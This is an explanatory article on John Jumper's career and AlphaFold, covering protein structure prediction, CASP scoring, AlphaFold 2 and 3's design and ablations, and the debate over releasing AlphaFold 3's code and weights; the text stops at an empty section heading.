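# John Jumper on AlphaFold, AI for science and responsible development

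## John Jumper's career and the protein structure problem

John Jumper, born in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1985, is an American chemist and computer scientist. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, he led the team that built AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions came close to laboratory measurements. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. People often cite AlphaFold as an example of what AI can do for science, so they ask Jumper what AI will do next and how its makers should handle it. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2025), a podcast episode, he remarked wryly that a laureate is "allowed to have an opinion on anything", and that people treat the opinion as somewhat valid even when it isn't. Jumper knows first-hand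 how one very successful scientific AI system was built, but his views on the rest of AI need as much checking as anyone's.

### Why a protein's shape matters

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living things. Some form muscle or feathers, others act as hormones or antibodies, and many are enzymes, which drive chemical reactions. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and DNA specifies their order. Biochemists call an amino acid in a chain a residue, and a chain can have from tens to several thousand residues. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme works because folding brings together a few residues, which may be far apart along the chain, to form a pocket that fits the molecule the enzyme acts on.

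*Envisioning Proteins*, from Jumper's old university, Vanderbilt, describes a lecture in which he gave a medical example of this point. Several mutations associated with cancer may look scattered along a protein's sequence but sit close together in the folded protein. Their closeness suggests that they disturb the same part of the molecule, a hypothesis that a researcher would not get from the sequence alone.

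The hope of computing the shape goes back to the American scientist Christian Anfinsen, who made a protein unfold and then fold up again, and found that it took the same shape every time. Anfinsen concluded in 1961 that the sequence determines the structure. Hassabis (2024), in a Nobel lecture, cited the physical form of the idea, the "thermodynamic hypothesis": a protein settles into the shape in which the free energy of the system is lowest. (Free energy is the quantity that physical systems at a constant temperature and pressure tend to minimise.)

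In principle, one could search for a protein's lowest-energy shape, but in 1969 Cyrus Levinthal showed why trying every shape is hopeless. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), he calculated that a chain of only 100 amino acids could take at least 10^47 shapes. Trying them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, yet a protein in a cell folds in a few milliseconds.

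People often use "protein folding problem" to mean two different questions. One is how a protein chain reaches its final shape, and the other is what that shape is. AlphaFold addresses the second question, which is called protein structure prediction. A program can predict the final shape very well while leaving the question of how the chain reaches it mostly unanswered.

### A year and $100,000

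Without a good way to compute protein structures, biologists had to measure them. John Kendrew and Max Perutz produced the first three-dimensional models of proteins at the end of the 1950s with X-ray crystallography, which remained the main method. The researcher has to get cells to make the protein in quantity, purify it and crystallise it. X-rays passing through the crystal scatter into a pattern, from which the researcher works out the positions of the atoms. Most of the difficulty comes before the X-ray step, because no general recipe exists for crystallising a protein and some proteins never crystallise despite repeated attempts. A failure at any stage can send the work back to the beginning.

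Jumper estimates that determining one protein structure takes about a year of laboratory work and costs about $100,000. These are round numbers from a conversation, and the actual figures vary widely. He also told Google DeepMind's podcast that some doctoral theses reported only progress toward a structure, because the student needed to graduate.

Researchers deposit the structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. A slide in Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), listed 190,000 experimental structures in the archive and more than 200 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. At Jumper's estimate of the cost per structure, the experimental ones represent about $19 billion of laboratory work. AlphaFold learned from this archive, so its success depended both on AI and on decades of experiments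 that other people did, paid for and made public.

Structure determination was also falling further behind sequencing. Reading a protein's sequence had become cheap, but determining its structure was still expensive. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper* (2025) includes Jumper's remark that scientists were discovering sequences about 3,000 times faster than structures.

### CASP and its score

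For a long time, researchers had trouble telling whether their prediction methods worked. They tested programs on proteins whose structures they already knew, or adjusted a method until it gave the right answer for a particular protein. A method tuned on known answers may fail on new proteins, yet some researchers believed for years that they had solved the problem. Jumper has described this as scientists fooling themselves, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' account of a lecture he gave there.

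CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, tests programs on proteins whose structures other researchers have recently measured but not yet published, so teams cannot tune their programs to the answers. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected the sequences of such proteins and given them to teams around the world. The teams submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the measured structures.

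The comparison needs a number, and the usual one is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors' software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the residues that land near their true positions. It does so at four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein sit roughly one and a half ångströms apart. GDT is the average of the four percentages:

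GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of where they should be, P2 the percentage within 2, and so on. If a prediction places 60 per cent of the residues within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4, or 83.75.

A residue within 1 ångström counts at all four distances and earns full credit, while one that is 4 to 8 ångströms off counts only at the largest and earns a quarter. Anything further off earns nothing, no matter how far off it is, so one badly placed tail doesn't ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction. But a high GDT can also hide a serious local error, which matters a lot if the error is in the pocket where a drug should bind.

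For most of CASP's history, scores barely improved. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, teams had reached at most about 40 per cent accuracy before 2018, and 90 per cent would count as success. These figures correspond to GDT scores of about 40 and 90. The first version of AlphaFold won in 2018 with almost 60, which surprised the field but was still far below 90.

### From physics to DeepMind

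Before working on protein structure, Jumper studied physics and mathematics at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. In 2007 he went to Cambridge on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain, to begin a doctorate in condensed matter theory. The doctorate did not suit him, and he recalls in the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Prediction Problem* that his group's work had only one application, the high-pressure hydrogen at the centre of Jupiter. He left after a year with a master's degree and, as "an unemployed physicist", applied for jobs in finance.

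The New York firm that hired him put him into basic science instead of trading. At D. E. Shaw Research he spent three years on molecular dynamics, which simulates a protein atom by atom. The program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. The method follows directly from the thermodynamic picture, since a chain that obeys the right physics should fold into the right shape. The difficulty is that each step covers only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a single millisecond of folding takes around a trillion steps. To handle this, D. E. Shaw designed computer chips solely for these simulations.

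Jumper lost access to those machines when he started a doctorate in theoretical chemistry at the University of Chicago in 2011. He also knew no chemistry, and in the University of Chicago's *How an ‘accidental chemist’ honed his approach at UChicago* he recalls staying a week ahead of the undergraduates he was teaching. To make do with less computing power, he used machine learning in his thesis to build coarse-grained simulations, which treat a group of atoms as a single unit and so require far less calculation. The forces between these units must still produce realistic proteins, and a program can learn those forces from data. Jumper jokes that he must be the first person to go into AI because of a lack of computing power. By the end of the doctorate, a prediction for one protein still took roughly a week and a lot of computing.

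At Chicago, he also worked alongside experimenters. His supervisors, Tobin Sosnick and Karl Freed, in effect ran a joint laboratory for experiment and theory. In the University of Chicago's *Nobel laureate John Jumper returns to UChicago*, he says how much it matters for a computational scientist "to do the work that causes people to do new experiments". At D. E. Shaw, he had worried that his research, though fun, would never change what anyone did in a laboratory. In much of what he later said about AlphaFold, he applied the same standard of whether experimenters could use it.

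Jumper heard a rumour that DeepMind had quietly started working on protein structure prediction, applied, and joined in October 2017. DeepMind's team wanted to skip the simulation and train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict structure directly from sequence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that the work stalled after the 2018 contest, and that Jumper, who was still fairly new but had ideas from protein simulation, was promoted and led the rebuilding of the system with Hassabis.

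Jumper has written that Hassabis took a chance by letting him lead the team "just six months after finishing my PhD". Other sources suggest a longer gap. The BBVA Foundation, which gave him a prize in 2023, puts ten months between his doctorate and his arrival at DeepMind, and the Academy's account places the promotion later still. The six-month figure is best treated as his own recollection. By any of these accounts, he was very junior to be running such a project.

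### The prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the Nobel Prize in Chemistry on 9 October 2024 in *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024). Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction", so each received a quarter of the 11 million Swedish kronor.

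One half of the prize rewards Jumper and Hassabis for predicting the shape that a natural protein sequence takes, and the other rewards Baker for designing sequences that fold into a desired shape. In 2003 Baker's group published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a structure unlike any known in nature, and used crystallography to confirm that it had folded as intended. The distinction also matters for safety, because a tool that proposes new proteins raises different concerns from one that describes existing ones.

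### Leaving for Anthropic

Jumper stayed at DeepMind after the prize, and according to the Marshall Scholars' profile, he expected to remain in London for the foreseeable future. In June 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving for Anthropic, the company that makes the large language model (LLM) Claude. An LLM is a general-purpose AI model trained mainly to predict text. *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, a Reuters report (Singh, 2026), gives his last title at DeepMind as "VP, Engineering Fellow".

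He said he would take a break before starting. Neither he nor Anthropic had disclosed his role when The Next Web published *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, and coverage of the AlphaFold team that August gave no start date or job title.

His reasons are equally unclear. The Next Web connected the move with Anthropic's push into biology; in April, Anthropic had paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* includes the move among several departures that week and lists what top researchers generally weigh: money, computing power, a company's prospects, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. All of this is commentary by others, and the reports of his announcement contain no statement from Jumper about which company develops AI more responsibly.

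Later that summer the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team. Some members had left the company, and others had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, a DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, which would place them before Jumper's departure. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server stayed online.

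John Moult, who co-founded CASP, called the news "not surprising". He thought DeepMind had picked structure prediction because the company could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, and it had. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group pioneered methods that helped lead to AlphaFold, would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

"Done" here refers to the problem that CASP had posed in 2020. Many proteins change shape as they work or form parts of larger assemblies, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes and how other molecules will bind. Moult described "a whole string of these problems" that remain open. He doubted that the break-up would do serious harm because other groups had by then built their own versions of AlphaFold and were extending them. Their work is a good reason to expect the existing tools to survive, but it is weaker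 evidence that progress on the open problems will continue, since no group has yet produced an equivalent of AlphaFold 2 for those.

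## How AlphaFold 2 was built and what Jumper learned from it

AlphaFold 1, which won CASP in 2018, applied a method from image recognition to evolutionary data. Related species have related proteins, whose sequences differ slightly. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match. Biologists can line up hundreds of related sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), with each sequence in its own row and corresponding residues in the same column. If two columns change together, their residues are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

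The correlations between all pairs of columns form a square grid of numbers, much like an image, and so do the distances between all pairs of residues. DeepMind's team trained a convolutional neural network, then the usual design for recognising images, to turn the first grid into the second. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), the network produced a range of probabilities for each distance. A separate program then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted these probabilities. Jumper told the Chemistry World journalist Durrani that the network was "the exact same as an image recognition network". He remembered thinking that the team had to bring in more understanding of protein physics.

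### Starting over

According to the slides of Jumper's Nobel lecture, the team next tried for a while to predict structures with no evolutionary data. This made the task much harder, but they wanted to learn how to build physics into a network, and the restriction forced them to throw away their existing, highly tuned system. During this period they developed an early structure module, a network that outputs the positions of residues instead of a grid of distances.

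Around October 2018, the team fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into the structure module. This hybrid scored about 2 GDT below the published AlphaFold 1, but Jumper took the result as a strong sign that end-to-end prediction would work, because an early attempt had come close to a heavily tuned system. In end-to-end prediction, a single network goes all the way from sequence data to atomic positions, so training on errors in the final shape can adjust every part of it. AlphaFold 1's network learned only to predict distances and did not learn from those errors.

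They then went back to evolutionary data with a new kind of network. They hid parts of the alignment and trained the network to fill them in. To do this well, the network had to learn which positions change together, so nobody had to choose a formula for the correlations in advance. They also replaced much of the image-recognition machinery with attention, an operation that lets a network learn which parts of its input matter to which other parts. They applied it alternately along the rows of the alignment (within one protein) and down the columns (across species). According to the slides, the result was "almost immediately better than our earlier work".

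*Folding Into Greatness* (Mihai, 2025) quotes Jumper as saying that the team had by then "moved entirely to the machine learning side of the fence". AlphaFold 2 doesn't simulate folding. Jumper had wanted more physics, and the team used their knowledge of physics and evolution to decide which pieces of information the network should combine, but they left the rest to training.

### The result in 2020

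The team entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 contest. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025), a review article, it scored 244.0 in the official ranking, and the runner-up, David Baker's group, scored 92.1. Each score is the sum of how far a group stood above the average entry on each protein, so the gap doesn't mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.6 times as accurate.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the Nature paper describing the system, reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. Both measures leave out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues. Jumper later said that his team had about a third of the error of any other group, which fits the backbone figures but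 slightly overstates the advantage when side chains are included.

The team also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains whose structures had appeared after the training data cutoff and which had no close relative in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. This test was harder than CASP in one respect, because it scored whole chains, while CASP had scored compact sections called domains separately.

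Moult told Durrani that the 2018 result had been a surprise, "but not one that blew your socks off", because other groups had come close. In 2020 the organisers checked one difficult protein after another and found predictions with accuracy comparable to experiments.

### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences related to the protein whose structure it has to predict, and for any measured structures of related proteins. The search matters a lot for some proteins. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment of related sequences contained fewer than about 30, while going beyond 100 added little. They also reran the CASP14 proteins without two large databases that include sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 GDT. Most proteins barely changed, but a few lost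 more than 20 points.

The sequences go into the Evoformer, which makes up most of the network and works on two tables at once. One is the alignment, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues and holds the network's estimates of how they relate in space. In each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table influences which columns of the alignment the network compares. If two columns change together, the pair table can record that the residues are probably close, which helps the network interpret the alignment in the next block.

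The pair table also has to make geometric sense. If residue A lies 5 ångströms from B, and B lies 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The team arranged the calculation so that the entry for A and C draws on the entries for A and B and for B and C, which lets the network learn this rule easily without having it programmed in. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who had reviewed the Nature paper, considered this a general lesson in how to give a network prior knowledge. He noted that many groups, including his own, had been trying to enforce such constraints mathematically.

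The structure module converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats every residue as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely, and it starts with all of them at the same point. AlphaFold 1 had instead bent the chain at its joints, like a robot arm. Jumper explained the drawback in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), an interview recorded before he announced his move to Anthropic. A protein of 300 residues becomes an arm with 900 joints, and the program needs many small steps to position it. Free-floating residues can reach their places in about eight steps. The chain may break along the way, and a conventional physics program corrects the remaining bond errors at the end. This makes the chemistry look right but does not improve the accuracy.

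The module uses a method the team called invariant point attention to calculate how to move the residues. It places several points in the space around each residue, and residues whose points fall close together have more influence on each other. The result does not depend on which way the whole protein is facing.

The network then feeds its output back in as input, usually three times, which the team called recycling. To see the intermediate steps, they trained extra structure modules to turn the network's state after each block into a shape, which gave them 192 snapshots per protein. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the network had essentially found the shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the pieces almost until the end. Jumper concluded from these snapshots that, after the first few layers, AlphaFold 2 is "much more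 a geometry engine than an evolution engine".

### Scoring a shape in training

During training, a network needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. AlphaFold 2's main loss is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. Each residue's triangle defines a frame, a small set of axes fixed to that residue. The program lays the predicted frame of one residue over its true frame and measures how far every atom in the protein is from its true position. It repeats this for every residue and averages the errors. In simplified form:

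FAPE = average over all residues k and atoms i of min(|x(i,k) − y(i,k)|, c)

Here x(i,k) is the predicted position of atom i in residue k's frame, y(i,k) is its true position in that residue's true frame, and c is a cap that stops a few very large errors from dominating.

Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the network gets each half exactly right but the hinge wrong. Measured from any residue in the left half, the left half's atoms are in the right place and the right half's are not. About half of the comparisons have no error, so the network gets credit for the parts it predicted correctly. FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a loss based only on distances can't do, because the distances are the same in both. Jumper regards FAPE as one of the early breakthroughs and regrets that people hardly ever talk about it.

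### Confidence measures

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own errors. The first of its two main confidence measures, pLDDT, gives each residue a score from 0 to 100. It predicts the residue's lDDT, which measures how well the predicted distances between a residue and its neighbours match the measured ones. On 10,795 chains newer than the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual scores. pLDDT is therefore a good guide on average, but some individual scores will be misleading.

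The other measure, the predicted aligned error (PAE), covers pairs of residues. It estimates how far one residue would be from its true position if you lined up the predicted and true structures on the other residue. In the hinge example, every residue could have a high pLDDT because its neighbourhood is right, while the PAE between the halves would ideally be large. A biologist who looked only at pLDDT might trust the predicted arrangement of the two halves even though it was little better than a guess.

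The team also used the network's confidence estimates to select training data. They had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the measured structures. This considerably improved accuracy.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, many of which have no useful evolutionary record. AlphaFold 2 used evolutionary information in almost every block, but Jumper said on Google DeepMind's podcast that the network seemed to use it little after the beginning. In AlphaFold 3, the team confined this information to a few early layers and replaced the Evoformer with a simpler block, the Pairformer, for the rest. This worked better than they expected, even for proteins binding to other proteins.

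They also replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which is trained to recover the original positions of atoms after they have been scrambled with noise. It does not need special rules for the protein backbone, so it can handle other molecules in the same way. But it more often predicts structure that isn't there. Wrong answers from AlphaFold 2 tended to look obviously wrong, Jumper said, while AlphaFold 3's can look plausible, which makes the confidence measures more important.

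Jumper objects to describing AlphaFold 3 as just a diffusion model, as people often do because image generators use diffusion. He tentatively infers that the large network that runs once before the diffusion stage has probably determined most of the protein's structure already, and that diffusion fills in the details. An image generator starts with vague coloured blobs and turns them into specific things later. With proteins, the large-scale arrangement is the hardest part, and AlphaFold 2 solved it last, after the local details. But a diffusion model that starts from heavily scrambled positions has to get that arrangement right first, which is why Jumper thinks the earlier network has mostly worked it out.

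### Many moderate gains

Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold 2 had succeeded through "18 doubles" rather than one or two home runs. (A double is a good hit in baseball that gets the batter halfway round.) His evidence is the ablations, in which the team removed one part of the system at a time and retrained it. Almost every removal reduced accuracy only slightly compared with the gap of roughly 30 GDT between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2.

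He often uses equivariance as his example. A network is equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. When the Nature paper came out, many researchers credited AlphaFold 2's success to this property, which was already a popular research topic. But removing invariant point attention, the component that built in this symmetry, lowered the score by only 2 to 2.5 points. AlQuraishi had expected the component to matter less than others did, but he still found the result "shocking".

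The component may still have contributed more than the small loss suggests. When the team removed both invariant point attention and recycling, accuracy fell by what Jumper remembers as 12 to 15 points. Either part could largely make up for the loss of the other because, as Jumper explains, the team had solved most problems in two ways. AlQuraishi adds that the geometric attention achieves a lot for its size, since it has only eight light layers, whereas recycling runs the whole 48-block Evoformer again. When Jumper says that equivariance "explains two or three" of the 30 points, he therefore claims more than a single ablation can support, because an ablation measures how much accuracy a part adds when everything else is still there. His broader point, that no single idea accounts for the 30 points, holds up well.

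He also says that a researcher who tests ideas properly will find nine out of ten of them wrong, and that this is a very good rate. An earlier version of the network combined attention with convolutions, the operations from image recognition. A colleague deleted the convolutions without replacing them, and the smaller network was surprisingly more accurate. The team would not have learned this by reasoning about which design was more elegant.

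### A hundred times the data

In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to start-up founders, Jumper argued that people talk too much about data and computing power and too little about research. As evidence, he said that AlQuraishi's laboratory had trained the AlphaFold 2 design on 1 per cent of the available structures and matched or beaten AlphaFold 1. He concluded that his team's ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, however, he described the same experiment as using about 15,000 structures out of 150,000. That would be 10 per cent, which would make the ideas worth only a tenfold increase in data.

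The original experiment supports the 1 per cent figure, so the 15,000 was evidently a slip. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) built an open copy of AlphaFold 2 that anyone can retrain, and trained it on random samples of different sizes. The smallest sample had 1,000 protein chains, or 0.76 per cent of the full set of about 132,000. With that sample, the copy reached an lDDT of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. With 10,000 chains it passed 0.81, close to the 0.83 it reached early in training on the full set.

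Even so, "a hundred times" is a rough figure. The two scores come from different sets of proteins, and CASP's tend to be harder, so a lead of 0.02 means little. The small samples also kept their full alignments, which carry much structural information, so the saving applies only to measured structures. Variety mattered too, since training on 2,000 chains from only 5 per cent of the known fold types gave worse results than training on 1,000 chosen at random. On the other hand, Ahdritz and colleagues trained these models only briefly and without the extra predicted structures, so longer training might have raised the scores.

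The experiment shows only that the new design needs far fewer structures to match the old one. Jumper's phrase also suggests that AlphaFold 1 would have matched the new design if it had been given 100 times more structures. Nobody can test that, because those structures do not exist.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that, over the history of AI, general methods with more computation have tended to beat methods with human knowledge built in. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that he doesn't love the lesson "as people try and apply it" and called AlphaFold 2 "the opposite of that". His main reason is that data are limited. Laboratories add only about 12,000 protein structures a year, so to get much better predictions soon, a team has to improve its design. He also says that just replacing the older convolutional networks with a standard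 transformer, the attention-based design behind today's LLMs, would have left accuracy about the same.

AlphaFold 2 did not win through sheer computing power either. The final training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU cores, which Jumper considers within reach of a university. AlQuraishi had expected to find brute force in the paper and instead found clever engineering that made it unnecessary. But Jumper also told the founders that the main demand for computing comes from all the ideas that fail. If nine out of ten fail, a laboratory with plenty of computers can find the tenth much sooner. Some of what he credits to research therefore also depended on computing power.

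The best reply to Jumper is that Sutton's pattern is about the long run. Built-in knowledge often helps at first and general methods overtake it later, so a victory in 2020 can't refute the lesson. AlphaFold 3 fits the pattern to some extent. Jumper's team took evolutionary processing out of most of the network, dropped the built-in symmetry and replaced a module designed around protein backbones with a method used in image generation. Jumper says accuracy went up, though the gain was small for single protein domains. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports an average GDT of 87.1, against about 85.5 for methods based on AlphaFold 2. Still, removing that much specialised design apparently didn't reduce accuracy.

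The reply has limits too, because AlphaFold 3 is still a custom-built system that works on pairs of residues and uses alignments in its early layers, and the team knew what to remove because they had run the ablations. Models that drop more of the specialised design are a fairer test. Protein language models learn from raw sequences and need no alignment, but in 2024 *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* still recommended AlphaFold 2 for predicting individual structures. Apple has since released SimpleFold. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) notes that it has a simpler design than AlphaFold and uses no alignments. If such a model matched AlphaFold across ordinary proteins, it would be strong evidence against Jumper's view.

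Jumper wants researchers to keep working on design, but with "some humility about which things go into your code" and which the network should learn from data. His team never gave AlphaFold 2 the distance between neighbouring residues, for example, because they knew it would be obvious from the data. On this reading, AlphaFold 3 is a correction that Jumper's own method produced. Built-in knowledge should help most where data are scarcest, as with RNA, for which the PDB held only 1,664 structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote. But they caution that nobody has shown that AlphaFold 2's design works where evolution leaves no correlated changes to learn from.

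## How AlphaFold was released and how the risk of misuse was judged

Outsiders need AlphaFold's code and its model weights, the numbers learned in training, to run it on their own computers. DeepMind released both for AlphaFold 2 when it published the paper. For AlphaFold 3, it at first offered only a website, then released the code and weights six months later under restrictions.

### Code, weights and 200 million structures

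DeepMind had promised at the 2020 CASP conference to share its methods, and in July 2021 it published the Nature paper and the source code. A week later it opened the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public centre that hosts biological data. The first version held more than 350,000 predicted structures, according to Hassabis in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world’s hands*. (Jumper remembers about 400,000.) They covered the roughly 20,000 human proteins and those of 20 other organisms, including yeast and the mouse. Stroe (2022) reported in *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science* that the database grew from nearly 1 million structures to over 200 million in July 2022. The predictions carry a CC BY licence (AIhub, *DeepMind and EMBL release database of predicted protein structures*, 2021),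 so anyone, including companies, may use them if they give credit.

Jumper described on Google DeepMind's podcast how biologists reacted. In the week between the release of the code and the release of the database, specialists ran the code and found it worked on hard problems, but other biologists assumed their own proteins would be harder still. Once the database was out, they could check without running the code. Many looked up their own protein, expecting to make fun of the result. One scientist asked on Twitter how DeepMind had got a structure that the scientist had determined but not yet published.

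This was a fair test, because an unpublished structure can't have been in the training data. But the evidence is anecdotal, and people with a striking match had more reason to post about it. Jumper also says biologists learned the system's limits within months, although he had expected this to take years. For example, they learned to check the confidence measures and found that AlphaFold is not sensitive to changes in a single amino acid.

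Jumper was most surprised by how useful the trained program itself became. He had expected scientists to build practical systems from the ideas behind AlphaFold 2. Instead they used DeepMind's weights unchanged, and some found uses the team hadn't planned.

In August 2026 Scientific American wrote that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free had reportedly caused friction inside Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. The article gives no names or dates, so it is hard to know whether this friction affected the release of AlphaFold 3.

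### A paper without code

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper, by scientists from DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, on 8 May 2024. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run, but not the code or weights. Outsiders could use the system only through the AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research. The server allowed ten predictions a day and offered a fixed list of small molecules, so users could not enter a potential drug of their own, although one of the paper's central claims was better prediction of how such molecules bind.

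Scientists protested within hours. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to Nature's editors, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that nobody outside the companies could test that claim. They wrote that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months and that even then nobody could be sure the copy performed like the original. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that he told the editors publishing without code would be a mistake, and that they then gave him no chance to review the revised version. By the end of May more than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter.

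The critics' best evidence was AlphaFold 2, whose open code other researchers had extended to protein design and to predicting how proteins assemble. AlQuraishi pointed out that researchers had also studied when AlphaFold 2 fails and what it has learned, which they could not do for AlphaFold 3 without the weights. Jumper's later remark that the AlphaFold 2 weights were useful supports their case.

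Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and weighs many factors, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". An editorial in Nature then argued that journals should engage with private companies, which fund most of the world's research and publish much of it without peer review. AlQuraishi saw a double standard, since the journal expects academics to provide their code. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University accepted that a company may keep its product secret, but he thought an article nobody could verify was "in fact an advertisement".

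DeepMind gave way within days. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs announced that they were working on releasing the model, with weights, for academic use within six months. DeepMind also raised the server's daily limit to 20. It released the model on 11 November 2024, just inside the deadline. According to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and only on request. IndiaAI, an Indian government website, noted that academics could now run predictions with potential drugs themselves.

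By June 2026 the code had a licence that also allows commercial use, but the weights did not. The software's home page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, still states that applicants get access at the company's "sole discretion". The published code covers only inference, which means making predictions with existing weights.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | July 2021 | May 2024 |
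| Code | July 2021, open source | November 2024, non-commercial at first; commercial use allowed by June 2026 |
| Weights | Open to download | November 2024, on request, for non-commercial research |
| DeepMind's server | None at launch | May 2024, 10 and later 20 predictions a day, non-commercial |
| Database | Over 350,000 structures in 2021, over 200 million in 2022 | None at launch |
| Commercial use of predictions | Allowed for the database, with credit | Not allowed for the server or DeepMind's weights |

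### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

Kohli gave a commercial reason for the limits. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes him telling Nature that DeepMind wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The ban on commercial use and the lack of an option to enter new drug molecules both fit this explanation.

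Skipper gave the biosecurity explanation while describing how Nature decides such cases in general. ASBMB's commentary *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind itself had never given biosecurity as its reason. Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*, mentions the server-only access under a heading about bioweapons but quotes nobody who called it a precaution. DeepMind's quick promise to release the weights also suggests that it had not withheld them for safety reasons. The only limit the company explicitly tied to biosecurity was a block on a few viral sequences.

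Other groups have since made DeepMind's restrictions matter less. AlQuraishi's group began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode in 2024, and an open reproduction called OpenFold3 had appeared by October 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies had teamed up to train it on their private data without sharing that data with one another. Companies that can't use DeepMind's weights now have an alternative, so DeepMind can no longer do much to prevent misuse of this kind of system by choosing who gets its weights.

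The newest systems, however, are closed again. In 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug design system that goes beyond AlphaFold 3. In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, a researcher writing as amorehead complained that outsiders could not run it and so could not verify its reported accuracy. Wankowicz and colleagues had made the same objection two years earlier, though this time the company made its claims without Nature's endorsement.

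### The 2024 biosecurity paper

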